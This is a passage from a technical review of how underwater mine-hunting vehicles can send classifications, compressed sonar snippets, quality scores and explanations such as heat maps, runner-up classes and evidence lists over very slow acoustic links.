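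| **Report without explanation** | | **74** |
| Second-best label and its score | as above | 9 |
| Shadow length | 0 to 20 meters, in steps of 0.1 | 8 |
| Image quality | 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Seabed type | 8 types | 3 |
| Detection threshold | 0.00 to 1.00 | 7 |
| Rejected detections since last report | 0 to 1,000 | 10 |
| Software version | up to 256 versions | 8 |
| **Report with explanation** | | **126** |

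The full report takes 16 bytes, half of the Micro-Modem's smallest data packet. That packet could hold three plain reports but only two full ones. At this size, the main obstacle is deciding before the mission which facts to include and giving both ends of the link the same definitions. Agreeing on ranges also prevents misunderstandings. For example, the detector that Danckaers and Seto used gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 2, so an operator who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 could mistake 0.87, which is below the middle, for high confidence.

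The format for aerial video can carry more information. The Motion Imagery Standards Board recommends video standards for US defense and intelligence agencies and for NATO. Its standard ST 0903 covers the data that accompany moving targets detected in video. stanag4609's *Standards baseline* gives the current version as 0903.6, of October 2021. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists a confidence level and a priority for each target, as well as separate counts of the targets detected in a frame and the targets reported. If the software detects 40 targets and reports 6, the operator can see that it left out 34, but not which ones or why.

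ST 0903 can also carry an "image chip", a small picture of the target much like a sonar snippet. According to the standard, as quoted in WestRidge Systems' *VChip*, the chip is for "bandwidth constrained environments" where the operator has no access to the video. The message can contain the picture itself or the address of a stored copy. An address takes up less space but is useful only if the operator can download the picture in time.

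Equipment may not support every field in the standard. RidgeRun's *LibMISB* lists the items that one software library supports, which include the confidence level and the number of targets reported, but not the number detected or the image chip. The company offers to add others on request. Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI metadata* describes a screen that shows each target's label and confidence, and the algorithm's name and version. A target stays on the list until the connection ends, even after it has left the picture, so an old classification can look current.

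Many military systems, including the map software on soldiers' handheld devices, exchange positions in a simpler format called Cursor on Target. Its basic message gives an object's type, its position and the time the information expires. The position comes with an error estimate, but no basic field holds a classifier's confidence. An open "detail" section can hold almost anything that the receiving software can interpret. Because the format is text, even a short message is a few hundred bytes long, and 300 bytes would take about five seconds to send at 498 bits per second.

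Video systems can convert their data into this format. ImpleoTV's *STANAG On Demand Version 1.1.4*, for instance, supports the conversion standard MISB 0805.1 and an older version of the moving-target standard, 0903.3. A converter that fills in only the basic fields would put the target on the soldier's map but omit its confidence score and image chip, even if the drone had sent both.

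## Can the sensor image itself be sent?

The US Navy was sending sonar images through the water by sound more than 30 years ago. Its Advanced Unmanned Search System (AUSS) was an untethered vehicle for finding lost objects on the deep seabed. *Deep-Ocean Search and Inspection* (Uhrich and Watson, 1992) reports that the vehicle sent images and other data to its ship at up to 4,800 bits per second. At that rate, an uncompressed camera image of 512 by 384 pixels would have taken five and a half minutes. With compression or a lower resolution, a new image could arrive every 30 seconds or less, and the vehicle collected 461 images on one dive.

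The operators used these images much as mine hunters would. When a promising object appeared on the sonar, they marked it, paused the search and sent the vehicle to photograph it and then return to where it had stopped. They could change the resolution and compression at any time, or ask for a camera image again with different processing. On one dive, AUSS searched 7.5 square nautical miles in 8.5 hours, inspected several false targets and established that the lost object was not there. The program lost its funding in 1992, after 45 dives.

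AUSS had a fast link because its ship stayed near the vehicle. *CAPTURE*, a paper by Murphy, Walls and colleagues on a later system for sending images, calls keeping a ship directly above a vehicle "acoustic tethering" and describes it as impractical for many missions. It is clearly impractical over a suspected minefield. The link from a distant vehicle is far slower, so the image has to be much smaller.

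### Rebuilding a snippet from stored tiles

The tile library that the vehicle and the ship share in Danckaers and Seto's system holds 15,992 small tiles, which the researchers cut from 500 side-scan images made by several types of sonar. Sending a snippet takes four steps:

1. The vehicle cuts the snippet into 112 tiles of 10 by 10 pixels.
2. It compares each tile with those in the library and picks the nearest match. The distance between two tiles is √Σ(*Tⱼ* − *Cⱼ*)², where *Tⱼ* and *Cⱼ* are the brightness of pixel *j* in the new tile and the library tile.
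3. It sends the library number of each match. Fourteen bits are enough for one number, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.
4. The ship's computer looks up the numbers and puts the stored tiles together in the same order.

Engineers call this vector quantization. Danckaers and Seto chose it after trying four methods on one sonar image. JPEG2000, a standard image format, made the file 9.4 times smaller. SPIHT, a method that uses wavelets to separate an image into coarse and fine detail, made it 26 times smaller, and the tiles made it 252 times smaller. The tiles also did the most damage to the image. They measured the damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared error per pixel. The tiles' ratio of 18.2 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 31 gray levels out of 255, compared with 20 for SPIHT and 8.5 for JPEG2000. Because each method compressed the image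 by a different amount, the test shows which one made the smallest file, but not which gives the best picture at a given size.

Compressing a snippet took about 35 seconds on the vehicle's processor, or 68 minutes for the 116 flagged contacts in the earlier example, although the vehicle can compress them while it continues its survey.

### How small is the message really?

The figure of 252 does not describe the snippets that the system sent at sea. The paper contains several figures that seem to conflict:

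| Image | Original size | Compressed size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image, ratio given in the comparison | 5,537 bytes | 22 bytes (implied) | 252 |
| Same test image, file size given in the text | 5,537 bytes | 100 bytes | 55 |
| Snippet, 112 tiles at 14 bits each | 11,200 bytes | 196 bytes | 57 |
| Snippet, as sent | 11,200 bytes | 512 bytes | 22 |

Tile size probably explains the first row. Danckaers and Seto adopted tiles of 10 by 10 pixels but also tried 20 by 20, which cover four times the area and so need a quarter as many numbers. They report that the larger tiles compressed four times as well but looked worse, and that the smaller ones gave a ratio of about 60, which agrees with the second and third rows.

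The last row is harder to explain. Danckaers and Seto write that a compressed snippet did not fit into one 256-byte frame (a subdivision of a modem packet), so they used two and filled the unused space with zeros. But 196 bytes would have fitted into one frame. The software may have written each tile number as four text characters, which would take 448 bytes, though the paper does not say so. If it did, packing the numbers more tightly could halve the message without changing the picture.

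At 1,301 bits per second, sending 512 bytes takes about 3 seconds, instead of 69 for the uncompressed snippet. The smaller message is also more likely to arrive. Danckaers and Seto sent the top and bottom halves of the picture in separate packets, so if one packet in ten is lost, both halves arrive 81 percent of the time and at least one arrives 99 percent of the time. In their harbor trial, one half was sometimes missing at 200 meters, and the software left that part of the picture black.

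The later exercise in Scotland tested more of the chain. The recognition software found targets in sonar files, cut out and compressed the snippets, and sent them by acoustic modem to a surface vessel. Operators on board examined the rebuilt pictures and relayed them by radio to a command center on shore. The researchers fed the software recordings that vehicles had made during the exercise, at the rate a live sonar would produce them, so the exercise did not test a complete mission by a vehicle under way.

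### Can operators recognize mines in the rebuilt pictures?

In their abstract, Danckaers and Seto claim that trained operators can recognize targets in the received images as well as in the originals. Their evidence is a small check in which four sonar and vehicle operators judged whether each rebuilt image showed a mine-like object. The operators averaged about 18 correct answers out of 20. Danckaers and Seto state that this "was not a user survey" and that a controlled study of trained operators was beyond the scope of their work.

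The check does not support the claim in the abstract because it includes no results for the original images. Compression caused two errors if the same operators would have been right about all 20 originals, but it may have caused none if they would have been right about 18. Twenty pictures are also too few for a precise estimate, because an operator who gets 18 right could have a true accuracy from about 68 to 99 percent. The paper also does not give the number of pictures that showed mine-like objects, so the errors could be missed mines, false alarms or both. The result is a good reason to continue the work, and Danckaers and Seto present it that way in the body of the paper.

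Automatic measures of picture quality cannot replace such a study. Danckaers and Seto also calculated structural similarity, which compares visible patterns and equals 1 for identical images. A snippet with two clear targets scored only 0.31. A snippet of sand ripples with no distinct target scored 0.43, the highest of the five examples they discuss, but had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Neither measure assesses whether the details that matter to a mine hunter are preserved.

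A proper test would show the same operators both versions of each contact, with enough time between them that the operators do not remember the first. It would also need many contacts that the classifier had mislabeled, since the picture is meant to let the operator catch those errors.

### Detail that was never on the seabed

Every pixel in a rebuilt snippet comes from the library, so it was recorded in an earlier survey somewhere else. This hardly matters when the library contains a close match, but the software has to choose a tile even when there isn't one.

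The distance formula makes the software prone to certain mistakes. Suppose a tile is an even gray of 60 except for three pixels at 120, which come from a lifting ring on a mine. Its distance to a plain gray tile is 60√3, or 104. Its distance to a tile with three equally bright pixels in slightly different places is 60√6, or 147, so the software picks the plain tile and the ring disappears. The software can also add a shadow edge that isn't there, if random noise on bare sand resembles a stored tile that contains one.

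Danckaers and Seto encountered a gap of this kind. Their library had too few tiles with bright echoes to reproduce some highlights well, so they added more after the harbor trial. A new type of mine could reveal another gap, just when the classifier most needs checking. The vehicle can measure how far each tile is from its match, so it could warn the operator with an overall mismatch score, which would add only a few bits to the message. It could also send a shadow length measured on the original image, so that the operator could check the picture against it.

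Newer methods replace the tile library with a neural network. In generative compression, the sender transmits a short description of the image, and a network on the receiving side produces a realistic picture that fits it. This picture has no visible joins, so the operator has fewer clues that something is wrong.

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AquaScope*, used this approach to send color photographs between two phones under water, at distances of up to 20 meters, in less than 9 seconds each. Their encoder turns a picture into a series of code numbers. Transmission errors can change some of these numbers, and the receiver cannot tell which ones are wrong, so the researchers trained the decoder on messages in which up to a quarter of the numbers had been replaced at random. The decoder learned to produce a sensible picture despite the errors. This is useful for divers sharing photographs,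 but for a mine hunter it is safer to see a black area where a packet was lost, as in Danckaers and Seto's software.

*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can produce a clear, natural-looking picture of 256 by 256 pixels from a 16-bit message. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different messages, so most of the picture has to come from what the network learned in training. As the messages got shorter, an AI model that scored the pictures without seeing the originals rated their content almost as recognizable and well formed as before. But when the model compared the pictures with the originals, its scores for how well the content matched fell steadily.

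At very low rates, other systems that Zhang and colleagues tested produced deformed objects and implausible scenes. They call this "semantic collapse" and set out to prevent it. But an operator checking a classification might prefer a deformed picture to a crisp picture of the wrong object, because the operator can see that the deformed one is unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues' way of measuring how well a new picture matches the original would be useful for testing sonar compression. It gives separate scores for how much of the original content survives (recall) and how much of the new picture's content is genuine (precision). A picture that keeps three of four objects and adds one that was never there scores 0.75 on both. They tested it on everyday photographs, so a navy would need to repeat the tests with sonar images.

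The ethics statement of *Flux as a Codec* (2026) warns that the method's decoder "may hallucinate or alter visual content", which makes its pictures unsuitable as faithful evidence without further validation. *SDGIC* (2025) reports that early generative methods tended to add plausible details that did not fit the meaning of the scene.

Invented detail does less harm when the operator does not need the real detail. Murphy's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Progressively communicating rich telemetry from autonomous underwater vehicles via relays*, includes a compression method that classifies and synthesizes textures. Artificial sand around a real highlight and shadow might be acceptable if the software marks which parts are artificial.

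Software that cleans up a sonar image can also remove the evidence needed to identify a target. *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for counting salmon in rivers that reduced the data sent by more than 80 percent and improved detection. Encoding a frame took 3.1 milliseconds on a small graphics processor. The system achieved these results partly by suppressing acoustic shadows as unwanted artifacts and by sending the motionless background only once a week. Both choices are sensible for counting fish, but a mine on the seabed is motionless, and its shadow is often the best evidence of what it is.

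### Sending a rough picture first

Another way to save time is to send a rough version of the picture and add detail only if the operator asks for it. In Murphy and colleagues' CAPTURE system, the vehicle compresses the image with SPIHT and sends the largest wavelet components first. The ship can make a picture from whatever has arrived, and each new piece sharpens it. The early pieces remain part of the final picture, so the vehicle doesn't have to resend them when the operator asks for more detail.

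In a 2011 trial, vehicles sent a ship rough photographs of 2,047 bytes each. The operator asked for more detail on the fourth, and the vehicle sent more data until the ship had 5,529 bytes of that photograph. Other vehicles relayed the pictures and kept a copy of every piece they received, so a lost piece did not always have to be resent over the whole route. This could be useful over 20 kilometers. In a brief mine-hunting test the same year, another vehicle had time to send one side-scan image.

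Sending images can be slow in practice. In an earlier trial, in 2010, a ship received 15 color photographs over 3.75 hours, or one every 15 minutes on average. The data rate was about 35 bits per second, although the modem's nominal rates were 520 and 5,400. Murphy and colleagues attribute the difference largely to lost packets and scheduling. About an hour went to four photographs that were completely black because the vehicle had taken them on its way down or up.

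In *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues describe similar tools they built for ocean science, using JPEG2000. Their example, a color photograph of 480 by 360 pixels, is very rough after 214 bytes, much clearer after 3,632 and complete after 20,997. At 35 bits per second, those amounts would take 49 seconds, 14 minutes and 80 minutes to send. Operators can also select part of a seabed map and request it at a higher resolution.

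In 2022, Lindzey and colleagues used the tools to look for sunken cars. The vehicle surveyed the area with sonar and then moved closer to the ship to send its map over a better link. The operators saw a bump that might be a car and ordered a camera survey across it. They requested the photograph that the vehicle should have taken above the bump. It showed a hint of something in one corner, so they requested earlier photographs until they found the car. One or two successful transmissions per photograph were enough for them to tell whether it showed the car. One requested photograph never arrived, probably because of a software bug that appeared when many packets were lost.

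The sonar map also shows a weakness of rough previews. The cars were invisible when each map cell was more than 2 meters across, and the operators could easily distinguish them from stray echoes only when cells were 1 meter across. An operator who had seen only the coarse map would have had no reason to request a sharper one. Mines are much smaller than cars, so a navy can't rely on coarse pictures of a whole lane to show where to look. Previews are more useful for contacts that the classifier has already flagged. Even then, a rough picture that shows nothing suspicious is a poor reason to reject a contact, because the missing detail could distinguish a mine from a rock.

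### Sending a quality score instead of a picture

Sometimes the operator mainly needs to know whether the sensor is producing usable images, and a compressed picture is not a good guide to this. Bodenmann, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore-Launched AUV Surveys* that compression makes it hard to judge the quality of the original image. Danckaers and Seto's tiles, for example, smooth out noise, so a rebuilt snippet can look cleaner than the sonar image it came from.

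Bodenmann and colleagues sent scores instead of images. In 2022, their vehicle photographed the seabed at three North Sea sites during a 21-day campaign, up to 170 kilometers from shore and without a support ship. Its camera system, BioCam, also projected a laser line onto the seabed. Murky water dims the line, so the software used the brightest pixel in a narrow strip down the middle of each laser image as a quality score. When the score was around 500, nothing on the seabed was identifiable in the photographs. Rocks and sand ripples were clear at around 1,000, and above 5,000 the murkiness was negligible. A second score, the average brightness of the ordinary photographs, showed whether the lamps were working.

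After each dive, the vehicle surfaced and sent a summary by satellite. The summary divided the dive into 54 periods and gave the latest scores for each, along with the vehicle's average and minimum height above the seabed. It fit in a single satellite message of less than 2 kilobytes.

At the Miller oilfield, the first dive, 5 meters above the seabed, produced low scores. The summary also showed that the vehicle was holding its height well, so the operators sent it lower. The scores barely changed at 4.6 meters but clearly improved at 4 meters. After recovery, the photographs confirmed that the lowest dive had produced the clearest images. Without the scores, the operators would have discovered the problem only when the vehicle was back on shore. At another site, they saw low scores but kept the vehicle at 5 meters because old oilfield structures stuck up from the seabed.

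The same approach could help a mine-hunting vehicle, although sonar would need a different measure of quality, such as the network's estimate in the Portuguese trials. An operator who saw a low score would know that a stretch of the lane needed another pass, even if the vehicle reported no contacts there. The score would also help the operator decide how far to trust a snippet. But a score does not show what is on the seabed, and a summary includes only the information that its designers expected operators to need. At the third North Sea site, the vehicle ended its dive early. The satellite data showed that it had come too close to the seabed, but not why, so the operators made no more dives there. The full data, which they downloaded after recovery, showed that the vehicle had reached a deep hollow where the depth changed suddenly.

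## What reasons can accompany a classification?

A snippet helps the operator judge the object, but it doesn't show why the classifier labeled it "mine-like". Reasons for a label can range from colored overlays to written sentences. They differ greatly in size, and some are of little use without the snippet. The size estimates below assume a snippet of 80 by 140 pixels, as in Danckaers and Seto's system, and message fields packed as tightly as Schneider's method allows.

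### Heat maps

The simplest way to make a heat map is to cover part of the image and see what happens to the score. Suppose the software divides the snippet of the object on the sand into 112 patches of 10 by 10 pixels. It fills one patch with the average gray of the surrounding sand, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls from 0.87. Then it restores that patch and covers the next one. Some of the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

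| Covered patch | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the shadow | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Highlight | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Sand ripples beside the object | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Small stone near the edge | 0.90 | −0.03 |

The shadow mattered most, since covering it caused the largest drop in the score. The stone counted slightly against the label, so covering it raised the score. If covering the ripples had caused the largest drop instead, the operator would have reason to doubt the label.

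Engineers call this a perturbation method. It works with any classifier because it uses only the scores, but it takes 112 extra runs for one contact and about 13,000 for the 116 flagged contacts in the earlier example. Smaller patches give a finer map but take longer. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a heat-map comparison from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues used patches of 3 by 3 pixels for one method. Their radar images were 128 by 128 pixels, so each would take about 1,850 runs.

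Covering one patch at a time can also give the wrong impression. If half of the shadow is enough for the classifier, covering a single patch of it barely changes the score, and the map suggests that the shadow didn't matter. A method called LIME avoids this by covering many random combinations of patches. As *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes, it then trains a simple model on the results, which for a snippet could be a weighted sum:

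score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₁₂*z*₁₁₂

Here *zₖ* is 1 if patch *k* is visible and 0 if it is covered, and *wₖ* is the estimated influence of that patch. The weights apply only to this image, so the software has to estimate them again for the next contact.

Gradient methods are faster. A neural network is a long chain of calculations, and software can work backward through it to find how quickly the score would change if any single pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest gradient map plots |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|, where *f* is the score and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*. One backward pass covers all 11,200 pixels. However, the software needs access to the network's internal calculations, and a tiny change in brightness may affect the score quite differently from removing the shadow.

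A popular variant, Grad-CAM, applies the gradients to the network's last convolutional layer. Each value in that layer summarizes a large area of the image, so the maps are coarse. According to *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023), Grad-CAM may not highlight every object accurately when an image contains several of the same kind. This could be a problem when a snippet contains two mines.

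Another variant, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image, often a completely black one. It changes the baseline into the real image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

contribution of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *b* is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The contributions add up to the real image's score minus the baseline's, so if the snippet scores 0.87 and a black baseline 0.05, they total 0.82. But a pixel that is black in both images has a contribution of zero, because *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. A perfectly black acoustic shadow therefore contributes nothing, even if it is the main reason for the label. Covering patches with black causes much the same problem, because a covered shadow still looks like a shadow. Bauer and colleagues, who used black baselines in their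 tests, urge care with claims about how a network uses shadows. Sand gray is a better choice for sonar, although the edges of a gray patch may also affect the score.

Different methods can produce visibly different explanations. Bauer and colleagues applied nine methods to six networks that classified military vehicles. Covering patches of the image produced fairly clean maps concentrated on the vehicle, while KernelSHAP, an extension of LIME, produced noisy ones. Several of these methods have also been applied to sonar. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses LIME to interpret a sonar classifier and notes that very few studies have applied explainable AI to sonar images. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) compares several kinds of heat map for mine hunting, but the heat maps did not improve operators' classifications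 in its tests.

A heat map with a value for every pixel is as large as the snippet, 11,200 bytes before compression. One value per patch, on a four-level scale, takes only 28 bytes. But the operator also needs the picture to see what was in the patches that mattered. The picture adds 196 bytes, even if Danckaers and Seto's tile numbers are packed tightly.

The autonomous vehicle could summarize the heat map instead of sending the picture. Bauer and colleagues used software to outline the target vehicle and its shadow in each radar image, then measured how much of the heat map fell inside each outline. One of their measures takes the *n* highest-scoring pixels in the heat map, where *n* is the number of pixels in the shadow, and reports the share that lie in the shadow. For example, if the shadow has 300 pixels and 210 of the top 300 lie inside it, the result is 0.70. Using such measures,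 they found that one large network's maps concentrated more on the target vehicle than on its shadow, while a much smaller network's maps showed less of a difference.

Two such numbers, for the highlight and the shadow, fit into 2 bytes. If both were low, the operator would know that the label depended mostly on the background. The weak point is the outline, which will be hardest for software to draw when the shadow is faint. Contacts with faint shadows are often the ones that most need checking.

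### Runner-up classes and contributing features

PAHD, a radar recognition system, reports which pixels mattered to its classification, along with alternative classifications. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (*PAHD*, 2024) developed it with the US Army Research Laboratory for commanders who must decide whether a vehicle belongs to an ally or an enemy. It works on images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many positions along a flight path into one detailed picture.

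The network treats each pixel as a point connected to its eight neighbors. Each layer updates every point using the average of the values around it, and later layers merge neighboring points. The software finds the points that contributed most to the result, traces them back to the original image and marks those pixels in red. It also lists the most probable classes. The paper gives three examples:

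| Actual vehicle | First choice | Second choice | Where the red pixels were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 2S1, 52.61% | ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, 33.52% | On the vehicle and its shadow |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | BMP-2 fighting vehicle, 46.41% | BTR-70, 39.23% | Scattered over the background |
| T-72 tank | BRDM-2 scout car, 26.64% | T-72, 25.42% | Mostly on the background |

In both errors, the correct class ranked second. An operator who received only "BRDM-2" would not have known that a tank was almost as likely. A close second choice matters most when it would change the decision. If a sonar contact could be either of two kinds of mine, the operator can mark it on the chart without knowing which, but if it could be a mine or an oil drum, another pass is worthwhile.

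The correct 2S1 label in the first row scored only 6 points higher than the wrong label in the second, so the percentages alone did little to separate them. The red pixels were more informative. Wijeratne and colleagues report that correct classifications rely mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while errors often rely on the background. They advise commanders not to depend solely on the classifier when it has made an error. Because a commander doesn't know when that has happened, following this advice in practice means distrusting a label whenever the red pixels lie mostly off the target.

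It is unclear how well this rule would work, because the paper doesn't report how often correct labels also rely on the background. PAHD correctly labeled 99.2 percent of the vehicles in a standard test set. At that accuracy, if the rule caught every error but also flagged 5 percent of the correct labels, the commander would get about six false warnings for every real one.

With ten classes, each class number takes 4 bits and each whole-number percentage takes 7, so the top four choices and their percentages fit into 6 bytes. A mask that marks each of the 16,384 pixels in a PAHD image as red or not would take 2,048 bytes before compression, and the commander would still need the radar image underneath.

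### Similar past examples

People often justify a classification by pointing to a similar example. In the NASA study *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Lee, Clarke and colleagues built a classifier that finds similar examples as part of its calculation. It classified photographs from a forest trail by whether the camera was pointing left of the trail, along it or to the right, so that a drone could follow the trail.

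The last layer of a neural network normally turns its internal features into a score for each class. Lee and colleagues trained a network in the usual way and then removed this layer. That left 200 numbers to describe each photograph. To classify a new photograph, the software compares its numbers, *u*, with the numbers *v* of each of the 15,488 training photographs, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

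The distance is 0 when the two sets of numbers are in the same proportions. The answer is then decided by a vote among the labels of the three nearest photographs, and the person sees all three photographs. This did not reduce accuracy. The new classifier correctly identified 89.8 percent of the test photographs, compared with 89.1 percent for the original network.

The examples determine the label, unlike a heat map that other software draws afterward. But the reason these three photographs were nearest is still hidden in 200 unnamed numbers, and it was sometimes a poor one. In one case the classifier matched the shadow of a tree on the path with the outline of a tree against the sky. In others it matched a path with rock walls, although a drone should fly toward a path and away from a rock wall. A person who sees the new photograph beside the old ones can easily catch such mistakes.

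Agreement among the three examples turned out to be an imperfect guide:

| Vote | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 4,287 | 261 | 94% |
| The nearest two disagreed | 216 | 181 | 54% |
| All three disagreed | 4 | 14 | 22% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidence does not reliably indicate correctness, because almost half of all errors came from unanimous votes. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because a split vote is still a useful warning. An operator with time to check only a few contacts should start with the ones that had split votes.

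The researchers also found a mistake in their own testing by looking at the nearest examples. Their first tests gave almost perfect accuracy, but nearly every test photograph had an almost identical one in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. They then split the data into blocks of 64 photographs and left gaps between the training and test blocks. Side-scan surveys could easily produce the same problem, since a vehicle often passes the same object more than once. If one pass goes into the training data and another into the test data, the reliability figure that the operator receives will be too high.

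Past examples need very little room in a message if the ship already has the training images. Fourteen bits are enough to number 15,488 images, so three examples with a 7-bit distance for each take 8 bytes. A library of that many uncompressed snippets would fill only about 170 megabytes on the ship's computer. The vehicle needs only the 200 numbers for each image, or about 12 megabytes. The ship and the vehicle must use the same version of the library, or the operator will see the wrong pictures.

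Sending only the numbers is risky, because the operator would see three sharp pictures of old mines and none of the new contact, and could easily think they had seen the contact itself. The distances help a little, because a large one shows that even the best match was poor. A rough snippet of the contact next to the examples would help much more.

The operator also has to be able to recognize what is in the old images. El-Mihoub, El Gadi and colleagues note in *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery* that raw sonar data can be hard to interpret by eye. Some researchers prefer to train on raw images because cleaning them up may discard information. El-Mihoub and colleagues found that preprocessing could improve detection, and argue that it also gives the software and its users a common basis for explanations. Cleaning still needs care in mine hunting, where it can remove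 the shadow.

### Measurements and named parts

An operator who gets no picture can still use a description of the object's parts and dimensions. In *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*, Dolph, Tran and Allen propose extracting such descriptions from a neural network. When a network classifies something as an airplane, some of its internal features may respond to wings, engines or landing gear. If software could label each feature with the part it responds to, it could report "airplane, because of wings, engines and landing gear" to a person on the same mission.

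This was a plan, and the NASA paper mainly tests whether the parts can be found. It runs a photograph of an airliner through a network and compares ways of displaying what happens inside. The first layer responds to edges and textures. A person can learn almost nothing from a direct plot of the features near the end of the network. But when the researchers traced those features back to the photograph, one emphasized the right wing, another the left wing and a third the cockpit. So the network had features that roughly matched named parts, at least for this airplane. The researchers recognized and named these features, but a dependable system would need to do that automatically for thousands of images.

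Reasons that name recognizable parts, such as a wing, may be harder to give for mines, because a mine on a sonar image might consist of a bright patch and a dark one. Measurements are more promising. The height of an object on a flat bottom is *hL* / (*r* + *L*), where *h* is the sonar's height, *L* is the shadow length and *r* is the distance to the side. For the object on the sand, an error of 0.1 meters in the shadow length changes the result by only about 2 centimeters. If the classifier had labeled the object as a type of mine that is a meter tall, whose shadow should be about 4.4 meters long, the operator could use the measurement to reject that type without seeing the image.

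A measurement can be a reason for a classification only if the classifier used it. Older programs took measurements such as shadow shape as input, so a message could truthfully state which one decided the label. A neural network works from the pixels. If separate software measures the shadow, the result is evidence about the object, but the network may not have used the shadow. The message should make clear whether a measurement is the reason for the label or separate evidence, because an operator who reads "mine-like, shadow 2.1 meters" will probably assume that the shadow was the reason.

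Five measurements (the object's length and width, its shadow length, its distance and the sonar's height) take 8 bits each. For each of eight possible parts, such as a lifting ring or a flat end, 2 bits would be enough to record it as "present", "absent" or "can't tell". The total is 7 bytes.

### Evidence for and against each identity

The reasons described so far explain why the classifier gave its answer. An operator who has to decide whether the answer is wrong also needs the evidence against it. The US Navy developed a display for this purpose after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program built a prototype decision aid for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defense alongside the captain.

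*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in early simulations with existing equipment mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout the exercise, whatever new information arrived. A longer list of reasons for that assessment would only have made them more likely to keep it.

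One part of the new display, called "basis for assessment", showed whether the system assessed an aircraft as a threat or a non-threat. It also listed the evidence for and against that assessment, what was unknown, and what the officer would have to assume to accept it. According to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, the software produced these lists by building one explanation for each possible conclusion. Every explanation had to account for all of the data, so where a fact didn't fit, the software added an assumption that would make it fit.

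The same approach could be used for the object on the sand. In this invented example, both explanations have to deal with the same facts:

| Fact | If it is a mine | If it is a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Height of 0.5 meters | For: matches a known type | For: common on this coast |
| Straight shadow edge | For | Against: assume an unusual shape |
| Thick growth on the surface | Against: assume it has been there for years | For |
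| View from the other side | Unknown | Unknown |

The assumptions are probably the most useful part, because they show the officer what to check. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is a threat only if it is armed, which a friendly aircraft nearby could check. In the table, the view from the other side is unknown, which suggests making another pass. For the Patriot crew in 2003, one assumption would have been that a friendly aircraft's identification equipment was working.

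According to Hutchins and colleagues, the method assumes a fixed set of possible conclusions. If the object is neither a mine nor a rock, the software will still explain all the facts in terms of mines and rocks by adding more and more assumptions. A long list of assumptions under every heading may be the only sign that the correct conclusion is missing from the set.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the aid with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through four scenarios crowded with ambiguous aircraft, two with the aid and two without it. With the aid, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when these contacts may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. The number of aircraft they warned or targeted with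 radar did not differ.

The researchers did not have the resources to test each part of the display separately, so their results don't show how much of this was due to the lists of evidence. The teams mostly used other parts, which showed an aircraft's track and the responses due. They rated "basis for assessment" as a substantial help when the data conflicted and there was time to read it, and rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. These ratings are the opinions of experienced officers, not measured reductions in mistakes. The teams also found the text-heavy parts of the display harder to use.

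A simpler display fared worse. It used colored squares to show whether each of a set of facts about an aircraft fit the typical pattern of a threat. The officers didn't like it much and didn't use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

To send a list of evidence through the water, the ship and the vehicle could store the same numbered list of 32 standard facts. Each fact sent would take 5 bits for its number, plus 2 bits per possible identity to mark it as "for", "against", "unknown" or "assumed". Eight facts and two identities would take 9 bytes. The difficult part is writing the rules that connect each fact to each identity. When the label comes from a neural network, those rules form a second classifier that may disagree with the network, and the operator should be told when it does.

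### Written descriptions

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could describe a contact to an operator in ordinary language, such as "Box-shaped object about 0.5 m tall, with a straight-edged shadow, on flat sand." General models describe sonar images poorly because they have learned mostly from photographs. *SonarLLM* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate sonar component to an existing model. The component uses the distance and direction of each part of the image from the sonar, and removing that information lowered the model's average sonar score by about 10 points.

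On sonar images alone, SonarLLM recognized objects correctly in 64.7 percent of cases, counted them correctly in 84.7 percent and scored 66.5 percent on questions about the images. Its average of 72.0 percent was 34.4 points higher than the next best model's. Two much larger general models averaged about 29 percent, so a navy can't expect good results on sonar just by choosing a larger model.

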